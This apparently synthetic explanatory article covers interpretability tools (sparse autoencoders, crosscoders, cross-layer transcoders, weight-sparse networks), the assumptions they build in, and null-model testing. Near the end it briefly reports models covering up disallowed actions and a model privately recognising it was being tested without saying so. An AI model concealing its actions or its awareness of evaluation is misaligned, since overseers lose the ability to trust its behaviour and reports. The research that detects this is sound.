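# Building structural assumptions into interpretability tools, or testing them after training

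## What the tools are and where their assumptions enter

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network as well as its behavior. Developers write the training procedure but not what the network learns, and the result is millions or billions of unlabeled parameters. To get a readable description, researchers often train a second, simpler model on the network's internal activity. The best-known such tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a long list of numbers as a short list of active units, many of which a person can name.

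Every interpretability tool rests on assumptions about the network's structure. Some researchers build in many assumptions from the start, for example that the units are sparse, that they add together, or that one unit persists over many layers. Others fit a tool with fewer assumptions and look for structure afterward. The choice matters because a tool can return the structure built into it even if the network doesn't have it.

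### Activations and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to thousands of entries. The vector then passes through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set it out, each part computes an update and adds it to what was there:

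vector after attention = vector before + attention output

vector after MLP = vector after attention + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the parts before it. Researchers say a layer "reads from" the stream when it takes the stream as input and "writes to" it when it adds its output. An activation is the vector at any one point for one token, such as the residual stream after layer 10 or the output of the MLP in layer 3.

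### Why single neurons are hard to read

A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, whether or not a tool finds it. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and warned against settling on one too early. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to causally affect how the network handles it.

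The obvious place to look for a feature is a neuron, which is one entry of the vector inside an MLP. Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Features are even harder to find in the residual stream because its individual entries have no special status. One could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read it, and get a network that computes the same thing.

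A common explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks trained to compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then recover the list. In one case they used five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning usually zero, the network fitted additional features into the same two dimensions.

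An example with five features in two dimensions shows why sparsity matters. The features' directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the measurement is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighboring direction, and −0.81 along the other two. A network can remove the leakage by subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero, which leaves 0.69 for the first feature and nothing for the rest. If the first and third features are both active at strength 1, their vectors add up to one of length 0.62 along the second direction. After the same subtraction, only the second feature has a positive value, although it is inactive, and the two active features are set to zero. Such errors are rare if features are rarely active, so the extra capacity can be worth them.

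Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because a neuron can take on two meanings without superposition, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a single neuron either fires or does not, and the text contains one of four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for the first two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

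Superposition also presupposes that features are directions in the first place. That is the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give it two core claims: a network combines concepts by adding their vectors, and it represents a concept's intensity by the scale of its vector. In symbols, an activation x is approximately

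x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where φᵢ is the direction of feature i and αᵢ is its strength on the token in question. The weak version of the hypothesis holds that some concepts work this way, and the strong version that all of them do. The weak version has a fair amount of support, including experiments in which adding a single direction to a network's activations changes its behavior as intended. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong version is false for some models.

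### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers studied this problem for decades as sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) solves it approximately and scales to very large datasets. Its units are called latents, but much of the literature also calls them "features", which blurs the difference between what the tool has learned and what the network represents.

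Let x be an activation. The SAE's encoder computes how active each of its m latents is:

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts all of these quantities to minimize, on average over a large set of activations,

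L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the size of the latent activations and weighted by λ, a number the researcher chooses. Researchers usually want a low L0, the number of latents active on a token, but they penalize L1 instead because L0 changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. They also tend to fix the decoder norm, the length of each decoder direction, at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate, without making the activations any sparser.

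Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron MLP. They chose SAEs over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the network itself could not. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have similar limits.

For example, suppose an SAE has three latents with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Its offsets are zero, and the rows of W are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activation x = (3, 4), multiplying W by x gives −1, −2 and 5, which ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), an exact reconstruction with one active latent. With λ = 1, the loss is 5.

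But 3d₁ + 4d₂ is also exactly (3, 4). This description uses two latents and has a loss of 7, so training favors the single latent. Suppose the network had actually combined two separate features, with strengths 3 and 4. The activation would be the same, and on this token the penalty would still favor d₃. Other tokens can help, because an SAE will need d₁ and d₂ anyway if the two features often appear alone. Whether it also learns a latent for their combination depends on how often they occur together and how many latents it has available.

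The penalty also shrinks activations. Lowering f₃ from 5 to 4.5 gives the reconstruction (2.7, 3.6), which adds 0.25 of squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.5, so the loss falls to 4.75. This shrinkage is one reason many researchers now control the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the k most active latents on each token. BatchTopK, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced, keeps the B × k strongest activations across a batch of B tokens, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.

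### Transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the network computed it. A transcoder partly addresses this by predicting an MLP's output from its input. The encoder, decoder and penalty are the same as in an SAE, and only the target differs. Because the transcoder replaces the MLP, Dunefsky and colleagues could express the direct effect of one latent on a later one as the earlier latent's activation times a number that is the same for every input. That number is the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction with the later latent's encoder weights. No such number exists for SAEs on either side of an MLP, because the MLP's nonlinear step lies between them.

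*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which takes activations from several layers or several models and predicts all of them. Each latent has a single activation, which the encoder computes from all the layers or models together, and a separate decoder vector for each layer or model. Model diffing compares two networks by the features they share and the features only one of them has. A crosscoder makes this possible by comparing the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors. If a latent's vector is long for one model and near zero for the other, the latent appears to be exclusive to the first.

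In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer 5, for example, is a sum of contributions from latents at layers 1 to 5. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs with up to 30 million latents on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, replaced the MLPs with them, and traced which latents influence which others on a given prompt. They compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), which are ordinary transcoders whose latents each read and write at a single layer.

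### Where the assumptions enter

The assumption that features add together enters through the decoder, which can only output a weighted sum of fixed directions. If a network stored some concept along a curve, an SAE would still return a set of straight directions, perhaps a large one. Sparsity enters through the L1 penalty or a rule such as BatchTopK. Sharing across layers or models enters because each crosscoder or CLT latent has a single activation for all of them. Lindsey and colleagues note that one could instead train a separate SAE on each layer and group similar latents afterward, and that a crosscoder in effect will "bake in" that grouping during training.

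Other assumptions are less visible. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) interpret minimizing the SAE loss as finding the most probable latent activations, given the data and a prior expressed by the penalty. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product over tokens. Under this prior, the latents active on one token are independent of those active on the next, and the expected sparsity is the same at the start of a document as 500 tokens in. Probably few people who train SAEs believe either is true of language.

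A tool's architecture guarantees some of its properties, whatever the data. The training loss rewards others, so training pushes the tool toward them as far as the data allow. The rest are free, meaning that the tool's design doesn't favor any particular outcome. A built-in assumption is any structure that the architecture guarantees or the loss rewards.

| Tool | Guaranteed by the architecture | Rewarded by the loss | Left free |
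|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | The reconstruction is a sum of fixed directions | Accurate reconstruction; few and small latent activations | Which inputs activate a latent; what its direction does to the network's output |
| Crosscoder | The same for each layer or model, with one activation per latent for all of them | Accurate reconstruction everywhere; few and small activations; short decoder vectors, down to zero | Whether a latent's decoder direction stays the same across layers or models |
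| CLT | Each latent reads at one layer and writes only there and later, with one activation for all those layers | Accurate prediction of MLP outputs; few active latents; short decoder vectors | Whether changing a latent's direction inside the network has the effects that the CLT predicts |

The table applies to tools trained with a penalty on activations. With BatchTopK, sparsity belongs in the guaranteed column instead, because the rule fixes the average number of active latents.

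A property that the tool guarantees is no evidence about the network, because the tool would show it on random noise. If the loss only rewards the property, finding it can be evidence, but only through a comparison. An SAE with 20 active latents per token may reflect activations that really are sums of about 20 features, or it may reflect a high λ. Telling these apart requires measuring how much reconstruction error the sparsity adds, and whether it adds more on data that lack the structure. Exclusive latents in a crosscoder are a similar case, because the loss rewards short decoder vectors and so can push a latent's decoder vector for one model to zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that many latents that seemed to exist only in a chat model were products of the L1 penalty.

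Only a free property, one that training does not impose, can count as evidence simply by being observed. SAE training does not use the effect of a latent's direction on the network's output, so Bricken and colleagues could use that effect to test their latents. If a latent is active on Korean text and also makes Korean tokens more likely to come next, the loss did not produce that agreement. CLT training likewise does not impose a match between the CLT and the network under intervention. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the network's, so they tested its account afterward by changing activations inside the network. A tool's faithfulness is the degree to which its account matches the computation the network performs, and not only the network's output.

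However, "free" describes the tool. A pattern that doesn't come from the tool may still come from the text or the network's architecture rather than its training. Researchers have found SAE latents that look interpretable even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### Circular confirmation and null models

Circular confirmation is the mistake of counting a result as evidence for a structure when the tool would have given that result even if the network lacked it. The physicist Arthur Eddington described an everyday version, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Ichthyologist Quotes*. A fish scientist casts a net, studies the catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. If the mesh is two inches wide, he would have reached the first conclusion even if the sea were full of smaller creatures. The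 mesh does not select for gills, so the catch is some evidence for the second conclusion, though one catch is a small sample and the conclusion may still be wrong.

The scientist could check the first conclusion by casting the same net into a tank stocked with small fish. If the net caught no small fish there either, the first result would not be evidence for that conclusion. In interpretability, the counterpart of the tank is a null model, a version of the network, data or tool with the structure removed. If the analysis gives much the same result on the null model as on the real network, the result is not evidence that the network has the structure.

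*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using null models routinely. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found statistically significant "brain activity" because their analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with fully random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted whether a review was positive with better than chance accuracy, although the network had never learned anything about sentiment. Presumably random weights still pass along some information about which words a sentence contains.

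Besides using random weights as the null, a researcher can reset a single block of the network, apply a random rotation to the activations, shuffle the labels, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Each null removes something different. Comparing against random weights tests whether the result depends on training, while a random rotation tests whether it depends on the particular directions the network uses. Twenty random draws from the null can be enough. If the real network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper also recommends that researchers report which kinds of explanation their method allowed from the start, and treat that restriction as an assumption, not a finding.

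To test the assumption about time that they had found in the SAE loss, Lubana and colleagues compared activations from two language models with a null model, an artificial series whose statistics stay the same at every position. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily with position in the language models but was nearly constant in the artificial series. In the language models, the preceding 500 tokens also accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. The number of active latents in a TopK SAE could not have shown the rise in dimensions, because a TopK SAE allows the same number of latents, k, at every position.

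## The case for building structure in during training

Suppose a researcher wants to follow one feature through an 18-layer network. Training a separate SAE on each layer produces 18 lists of latents. If the feature stays in the residual stream throughout, it will probably appear in all 18, and the researcher has to work out which latents belong together. Grouping latents that activate on similar inputs might work in theory, but Lindsey and colleagues expected it to be difficult in practice, particularly because SAE training is partly random, so SAEs on neighboring layers may divide the same information differently. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning the latents and their grouping together. Their October 2024 note was preliminary, but later cross-layer tools started from it.

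### Thirteen latents or three

Layers add to the residual stream without replacing its contents, so a feature computed in an early layer can remain available for many layers. Lindsey and colleagues illustrated the consequence with a hypothetical network. Features 1 and 2 are present from layer L onward. The MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3, which might mean "both 1 and 2", and all three features remain through layer L+4. SAEs on these five layers would have 13 latents in total, five each for features 1 and 2 and three for feature 3. In a causal graph of these latents, most arrows would run from a feature to itself one layer later. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents, with arrows from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3.

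A suitable crosscoder could greatly reduce the tracing a researcher has to do in a deep network. If a latent at layer 10 depends on a feature computed at layer 1, a researcher with per-layer SAEs has to trace the influence back through a chain of copies. With the crosscoder, the researcher can go directly from layer 10 to layer 1.

Lindsey and colleagues also suggested that some features may not belong to any single layer. A transformer often has more layers than a computation has steps, so two neighboring layers could each do part of the same step, almost in parallel. An SAE on either layer would capture only part of the feature.

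### Why the loss adds up decoder norms

With xˡ for the activation at layer l, a crosscoder's encoder and decoder are:

f = ReLU(W¹x¹ + W²x² + … + b)

x̂ˡ = cˡ + f₁d₁ˡ + f₂d₂ˡ + …

Here dᵢˡ is the decoder vector of latent i at layer l. Training minimizes

loss = Σₗ ‖xˡ − x̂ˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ¹‖ + ‖dᵢ²‖ + …)

The penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its decoder norms over the layers. Because the norms are included, halving an activation and doubling its decoder vectors leaves the penalty unchanged, so training can't reduce the penalty just by rescaling. SAE developers prevent the same rescaling by fixing the decoder norms at 1.

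Lindsey and colleagues preferred the plain sum of a latent's decoder norms for comparing a crosscoder's loss with that of per-layer SAEs and for finding latents specific to one layer or model. A more obvious choice might be the length of the concatenated decoder vectors, which is the square root of the sum of the squared norms.

Two examples show why the sum suits both. With λ = 1, a latent with activation 2 and a decoder norm of 1 at each of 18 layers has a penalty of 2 × 18 = 36, the same total penalty as 18 separate SAE latents with the same activation. With the square root, the penalty would be 2 × √18, or about 8.5, so the crosscoder would look better merely because it had merged the latents. If a latent instead has a norm of 1 at a single layer, giving it a decoder vector of length 0.1 at another layer adds 0.1 to the sum but only about 0.005 to the square root. Under the sum, a small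 vector therefore has to reduce the reconstruction error noticeably or training will shrink it to zero.

The crosscoder's penalty therefore doesn't itself favor latents that span layers. A crosscoder could give every latent a nonzero decoder vector at only one layer. The limited number of latents is what favors sharing, because merging 18 copies of a feature into one frees 17 latents for other uses. This helps only if the layers have features in common.

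### What the 18-layer experiment found

Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders on the residual stream at all 18 layers of a model and compared them with sets of 18 SAEs, one per layer. They used the same sparsity coefficient throughout and scaled the activations so that each layer counted about equally.

For the same total number of latents, the crosscoders had a substantially lower loss. Lindsey and colleagues took this as evidence that layers share a good deal of redundant structure. The inference seems sound, because a crosscoder would have no such advantage on unrelated layers. But an untrained transformer would presumably show some redundancy too, since its residual stream at each layer is also the previous stream plus an update. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the shared structure the network learned.

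At large compute budgets, crosscoders needed about twice as much training compute as SAEs to reach the same loss. Every crosscoder latent has encoder and decoder weights for all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs that each have as many latents as the crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues tried to reduce the compute by restricting each latent to a window of neighboring layers, but the loss changed steadily with the window's width, and no width stood out as a good compromise.

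The crosscoders did best on the number of active latents over the whole model, needing far fewer than the SAEs for a given reconstruction error. Part of this advantage comes from the counting, because a feature that persists through all 18 layers counts 18 times with SAEs and once with a crosscoder. But crosscoders are meant to remove that repetition, which is useful to someone who wants a short description of the whole network.

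Lindsey and colleagues then found that most latents had their largest decoder norm at one layer and faded gradually on either side, and that many remained substantial in most or all layers. Gradual growth would fit equally well with several layers building a feature together or with a single layer producing it and the next amplifying it. The researchers left the question open.

The crosscoder's most informative result concerns the direction of its decoder vectors, which can change between layers. Earlier work by Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all layers, with one fixed direction per feature, so it could not have found a feature whose direction changed. In the crosscoder, most latents' directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would produce, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent stayed strong. Some latents persisted through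 the whole model while their direction changed rapidly. Neither the architecture nor the loss favors drift, so the drift is better evidence about the network than the shared activations are. It suggests that layers don't merely pass features along unchanged.

In a further experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder to rebuild both the input and the output of an MLP. Latents that were about equally strong in both tended to have only weakly similar directions there, suggesting that drift may occur because the MLP copies features onto new axes. Some drift may also be only apparent, because a crosscoder identifies a feature by the inputs on which it is active. If an early layer represents one thing and a late layer represents another that always accompanies it, a single latent can cover both, and the change of feature will look like a change of direction.

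### Literal and isomorphic descriptions

Lindsey and colleagues warned that a crosscoder's simpler causal account probably differs from that of the underlying network. In the example with three features, feature 1 is present in the network's residual stream at five successive layers, any of which could in principle alter or use it. The crosscoder's graph shows feature 1 once, with a single arrow to feature 3.

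They described this as a choice between literal and isomorphic models. Neurons are a literal description because the network computes with them. SAE latents are less literal, and crosscoder latents less literal still. Adding an error term for whatever the latents fail to reconstruct makes the abstract description exact, in the sense that it predicts the same activations at every layer. They saw disadvantages in working with such a substitute but thought it "quite plausible" that the gain in interpretability would outweigh them. However, two systems with the same activations on one input can still respond differently when a researcher changes something inside them.

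### From crosscoders to circuit tracing

A crosscoder that reads from all layers at once is awkward for tracing causes, because a latent's activation may depend on layers later than those it helps explain. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also tried latents that read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones. This version needed three to four times as many latents as an unrestricted crosscoder to perform as well, but they found it promising for studying circuits. The CLT applies the same restriction to MLP outputs.

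Ameisen and colleagues developed the CLT into a method for tracing circuits in March 2025. They argued that letting a latent write to all later layers makes the resulting circuits much simpler, which is the 13-to-3 argument again. Their loss differs from the crosscoder's in a way that matters here. For a latent with activation f, the sparsity penalty is

λ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · f)

where c is a constant and ‖d‖ is the length of all the latent's decoder vectors joined end to end. This is the square-root version that the 2024 note had set aside. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting active latents. One latent that writes to ten layers therefore costs less than ten latents that write to one layer each. Unlike the crosscoder's penalty, then, the CLT's does reward spreading over layers, and the mere existence of many long-range latents in a CLT says little about the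 network.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model with a CLT and checked the model's most likely next token. The largest CLT gave the same token as the original model in 50% of cases, on a sample limited to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. It did better than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents.

To study a particular prompt, they added an error term at each point to close the gap. They also froze the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others) at their values on that prompt. The substitute then reproduces all the activations and outputs exactly, so it is an isomorphic description in the sense of the 2024 note. Its parts also interact linearly, so the influence of one latent on another is a single number. The researchers draw these numbers as a graph and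 remove the unimportant nodes. With their usual settings, this left a tenth of the nodes and reduced the explained share of the behavior by 20%.

In one example the prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph had a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to a latent that promotes "DAG", passing through latents that promote the word's first letter. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that it mainly affects where the model attends, which their method does not explain.

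They checked the mechanism by pushing the network's activations along a latent's direction and looking at whether other latents and the output changed as the graph predicted. The changes generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* later reported that, in a toy network with a known mechanism, cross-layer transcoders can rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of single steps.

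Researchers have also used crosscoders for model diffing. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on a base model and its finetuned version, and the latents fell into three groups: shared, base-only and finetuned-only. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses crosscoders on checkpoints from a language model's pretraining to track when linguistic features emerge. A latent whose decoder vector is near zero at an early checkpoint and long at a later one is a candidate for a feature that emerged in between. Benchmarks can show that a model has acquired an ability, such as detecting an irregular plural subject, but they show little about when and how the underlying representations formed. Matching latents from separate SAEs would be particularly hard here, because both the network and the SAE would differ from one checkpoint to the next.

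### Training the network itself to be sparse

All these tools place a second trained model between the researcher and the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the circuits found this way may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the network's own mechanisms. Working at OpenAI, they instead built the structure into the network by training transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others.

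After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They start by keeping all the weights and gradually lower the fraction, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limit activations to about 1 in 4. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream cannot easily spread a concept over many of them.

Gao and colleagues trained the networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and other units, that could perform it to a fixed standard with every other unit frozen at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse network had about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights connecting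 their units) as those in an ordinary (dense) network with the same pretraining loss. Removing only a circuit's units from the network severely impaired performance on the task.

Part of the 16-fold difference probably follows from the design, because a count of nonzero weights tends to be low when each neuron has few of them. The content of the circuits is stronger evidence, because training never rewarded units for being ones a person could name. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 edges. In an early MLP, one neuron is active on any quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string.

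Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One of their networks determines whether to close a nested list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. If that account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the network fail to detect that it is inside a nested list. The full network made this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability.

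In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), researchers removed weights from two vision transformers after ordinary training. This pruning made the weights more modular but did not make the circuits simpler. The suggested explanation is that a network can organize its computation around sparsity if the constraint is there during training, whereas pruning only deletes weights from a computation that is already organized another way. This would be a strong argument for building structure in early, but the study did not test it directly by training the same architecture with sparse weights from scratch. The study also cites work in which researchers factorized a trained language model's weights into sparse pieces and did get smaller circuits, so the timing may matter less than whether the method can create new units.

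*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, examines single weights in sparse networks. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense networks.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made the neurons sparse instead of the weights. Their five-layer network, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP and lets only the 8 most active ones through for each token. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then use the description to guess whether the neuron would be active on new examples. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense network with the same loss, 66.7% for a dense network with as many neurons, and 50% by chance.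 For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to give the correct token at least 95% of its original probability, and the median was 12.

A network like this can also be used to test the tools. Each MLP output is a sum of exactly 8 known vectors, so Korznikov and colleagues could check whether an SAE and a transcoder recovered them. They gave both tools the right number of latents and the right number of active ones. They then measured the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) between each true vector and the closest decoder direction. The average was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. Equally many random directions in this 256-dimensional space would average about 0.24. So even with the correct sparsity built in, the SAE's directions were often far from those the network used. The transcoder's additional constraint, that it must compute the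 output from the MLP's input, brought it considerably closer. This result gives some support for building in more structure, if that structure is correct.

### Whether sparse networks resemble ordinary ones

In a weight-sparse network, the sparse connections are undoubtedly part of the network itself, but nobody deploys such networks. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense networks of the same ability, and consider them unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Making a network sparser at a fixed size also makes it less capable. Widening it improves both capability and interpretability, but as of November 2026 Barez and colleagues still find it challenging to keep the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls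 the extra compute a "terrible cost". He accepts it because weight sparsity is a straightforward way to be sure that a circuit contains no interference weights, which are connections that exist only because features overlap.

If dense networks work differently, a clean circuit in a sparse one explains little about them. Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that the two are similar. Sparse and dense networks predict largely the same tokens poorly, and the long-list mistake occurs in both. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse networks together with "bridges", small maps that translate between the activations of a sparse network and those of a dense one. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single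 quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

The researchers call these results preliminary. They also note that a bridge is a kind of SAE whose latents are the sparse network's activations. Using a bridge to explain a dense network therefore brings back the original problem. The researchers trained the sparse network to match the dense one, and the sparse structure may still come from the constraint.

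Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues but also presented evidence that the circuits found in the sparse networks do not reflect the networks' "true computations". Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that freezing units at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Searching for the smallest sufficient circuit biases the results toward small circuits, and training a sparse network does not remove that bias.

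### Where laboratories stand in late 2026

The largest laboratories have moved away from complete decomposition as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring its progress empirically (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

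Anthropic, where researchers developed both crosscoders and CLTs, followed a year later. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had long aimed to decompose networks into interpretable components and describe how those components interact, but now prioritizes research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Another is the need to investigate actual misbehavior, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

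The tools that now receive attention still have built-in assumptions, though different ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaced the list of latents with ordinary text. One language model turns an activation into a description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward true descriptions. The method does not require sparsity or fixed directions, but it assumes that whatever the activation contains can be put into words. Anthropic used it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but did not say so in its output. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

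Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out the concepts at a middle layer by estimating how changes there affect the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that still uses a single linear map for each layer. Work on SAEs also continues, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new variant that works with averages over a whole conversation turn.

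Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questions whether a second model is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that better methods make most neurons legible as they are. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He adds that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

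## The case for fitting first and testing for structure afterward

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) expected a latent that became active at one layer to stay active at later ones, because the residual stream preserves information from layer to layer. They built a tool that allowed this pattern without requiring it, and found that, on any single token, most latents were active at only one layer.

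Each latent in a crosscoder has one activation for all layers, and its decoder norm at each layer is the same for every token. A crosscoder therefore cannot represent a latent as belonging to layer 3 on one token and layer 9 on another, even if the network behaves that way. The main argument for leaving a structure free and measuring it afterward is that the measurement can show the assumption to be wrong. A wrong constraint may still raise the reconstruction error, but that error is a total for the whole tool and doesn't show which latents the constraint has distorted.

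### What each approach fixes in advance

All the methods below start from SAEs or something close to them, so they assume that activations are sparse sums of directions. They differ in what they assume about a feature that persists across layers.

| Approach | Fixed in advance | Measured afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched by co-activation | A persisting feature is active on the same tokens at both layers | Which latents match; whether their directions change |
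| Separate SAEs, matched by decoder direction | A persisting feature keeps its direction | Which latents match; whether they are active on the same tokens |
| Multi-layer SAE | Each latent has one direction for all layers | The layers at which a latent is active on each token |
| Crosscoder | Each latent has one activation for all layers | How a latent's direction and decoder norm change between layers |

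The table runs roughly from fewer assumptions to more. In the first two rows, the assumption enters only after training, so a researcher can change it without retraining. The last two rows are harder to rank. A multi-layer SAE fixes the direction but leaves the activation free, so it could reveal latents that change layers. A crosscoder fixes the activation but leaves the direction free, so it could reveal drifting directions.

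### Matching latents by when they are active

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched latents in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model for which public SAEs exist at every layer. Each SAE has 24,576 latents. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run 10 million tokens through the model and record the activation of every latent at every layer.
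2. For each pair of latents in neighboring layers, compute the correlation between their activations over all the tokens. This gives about 600 million correlations for each pair of layers.
3. Apply a threshold of 0.95. A latent "passes through" if at least one latent in the next layer correlates with it that strongly, and "disappears" if none does. A latent with no such counterpart in the previous layer "appears".

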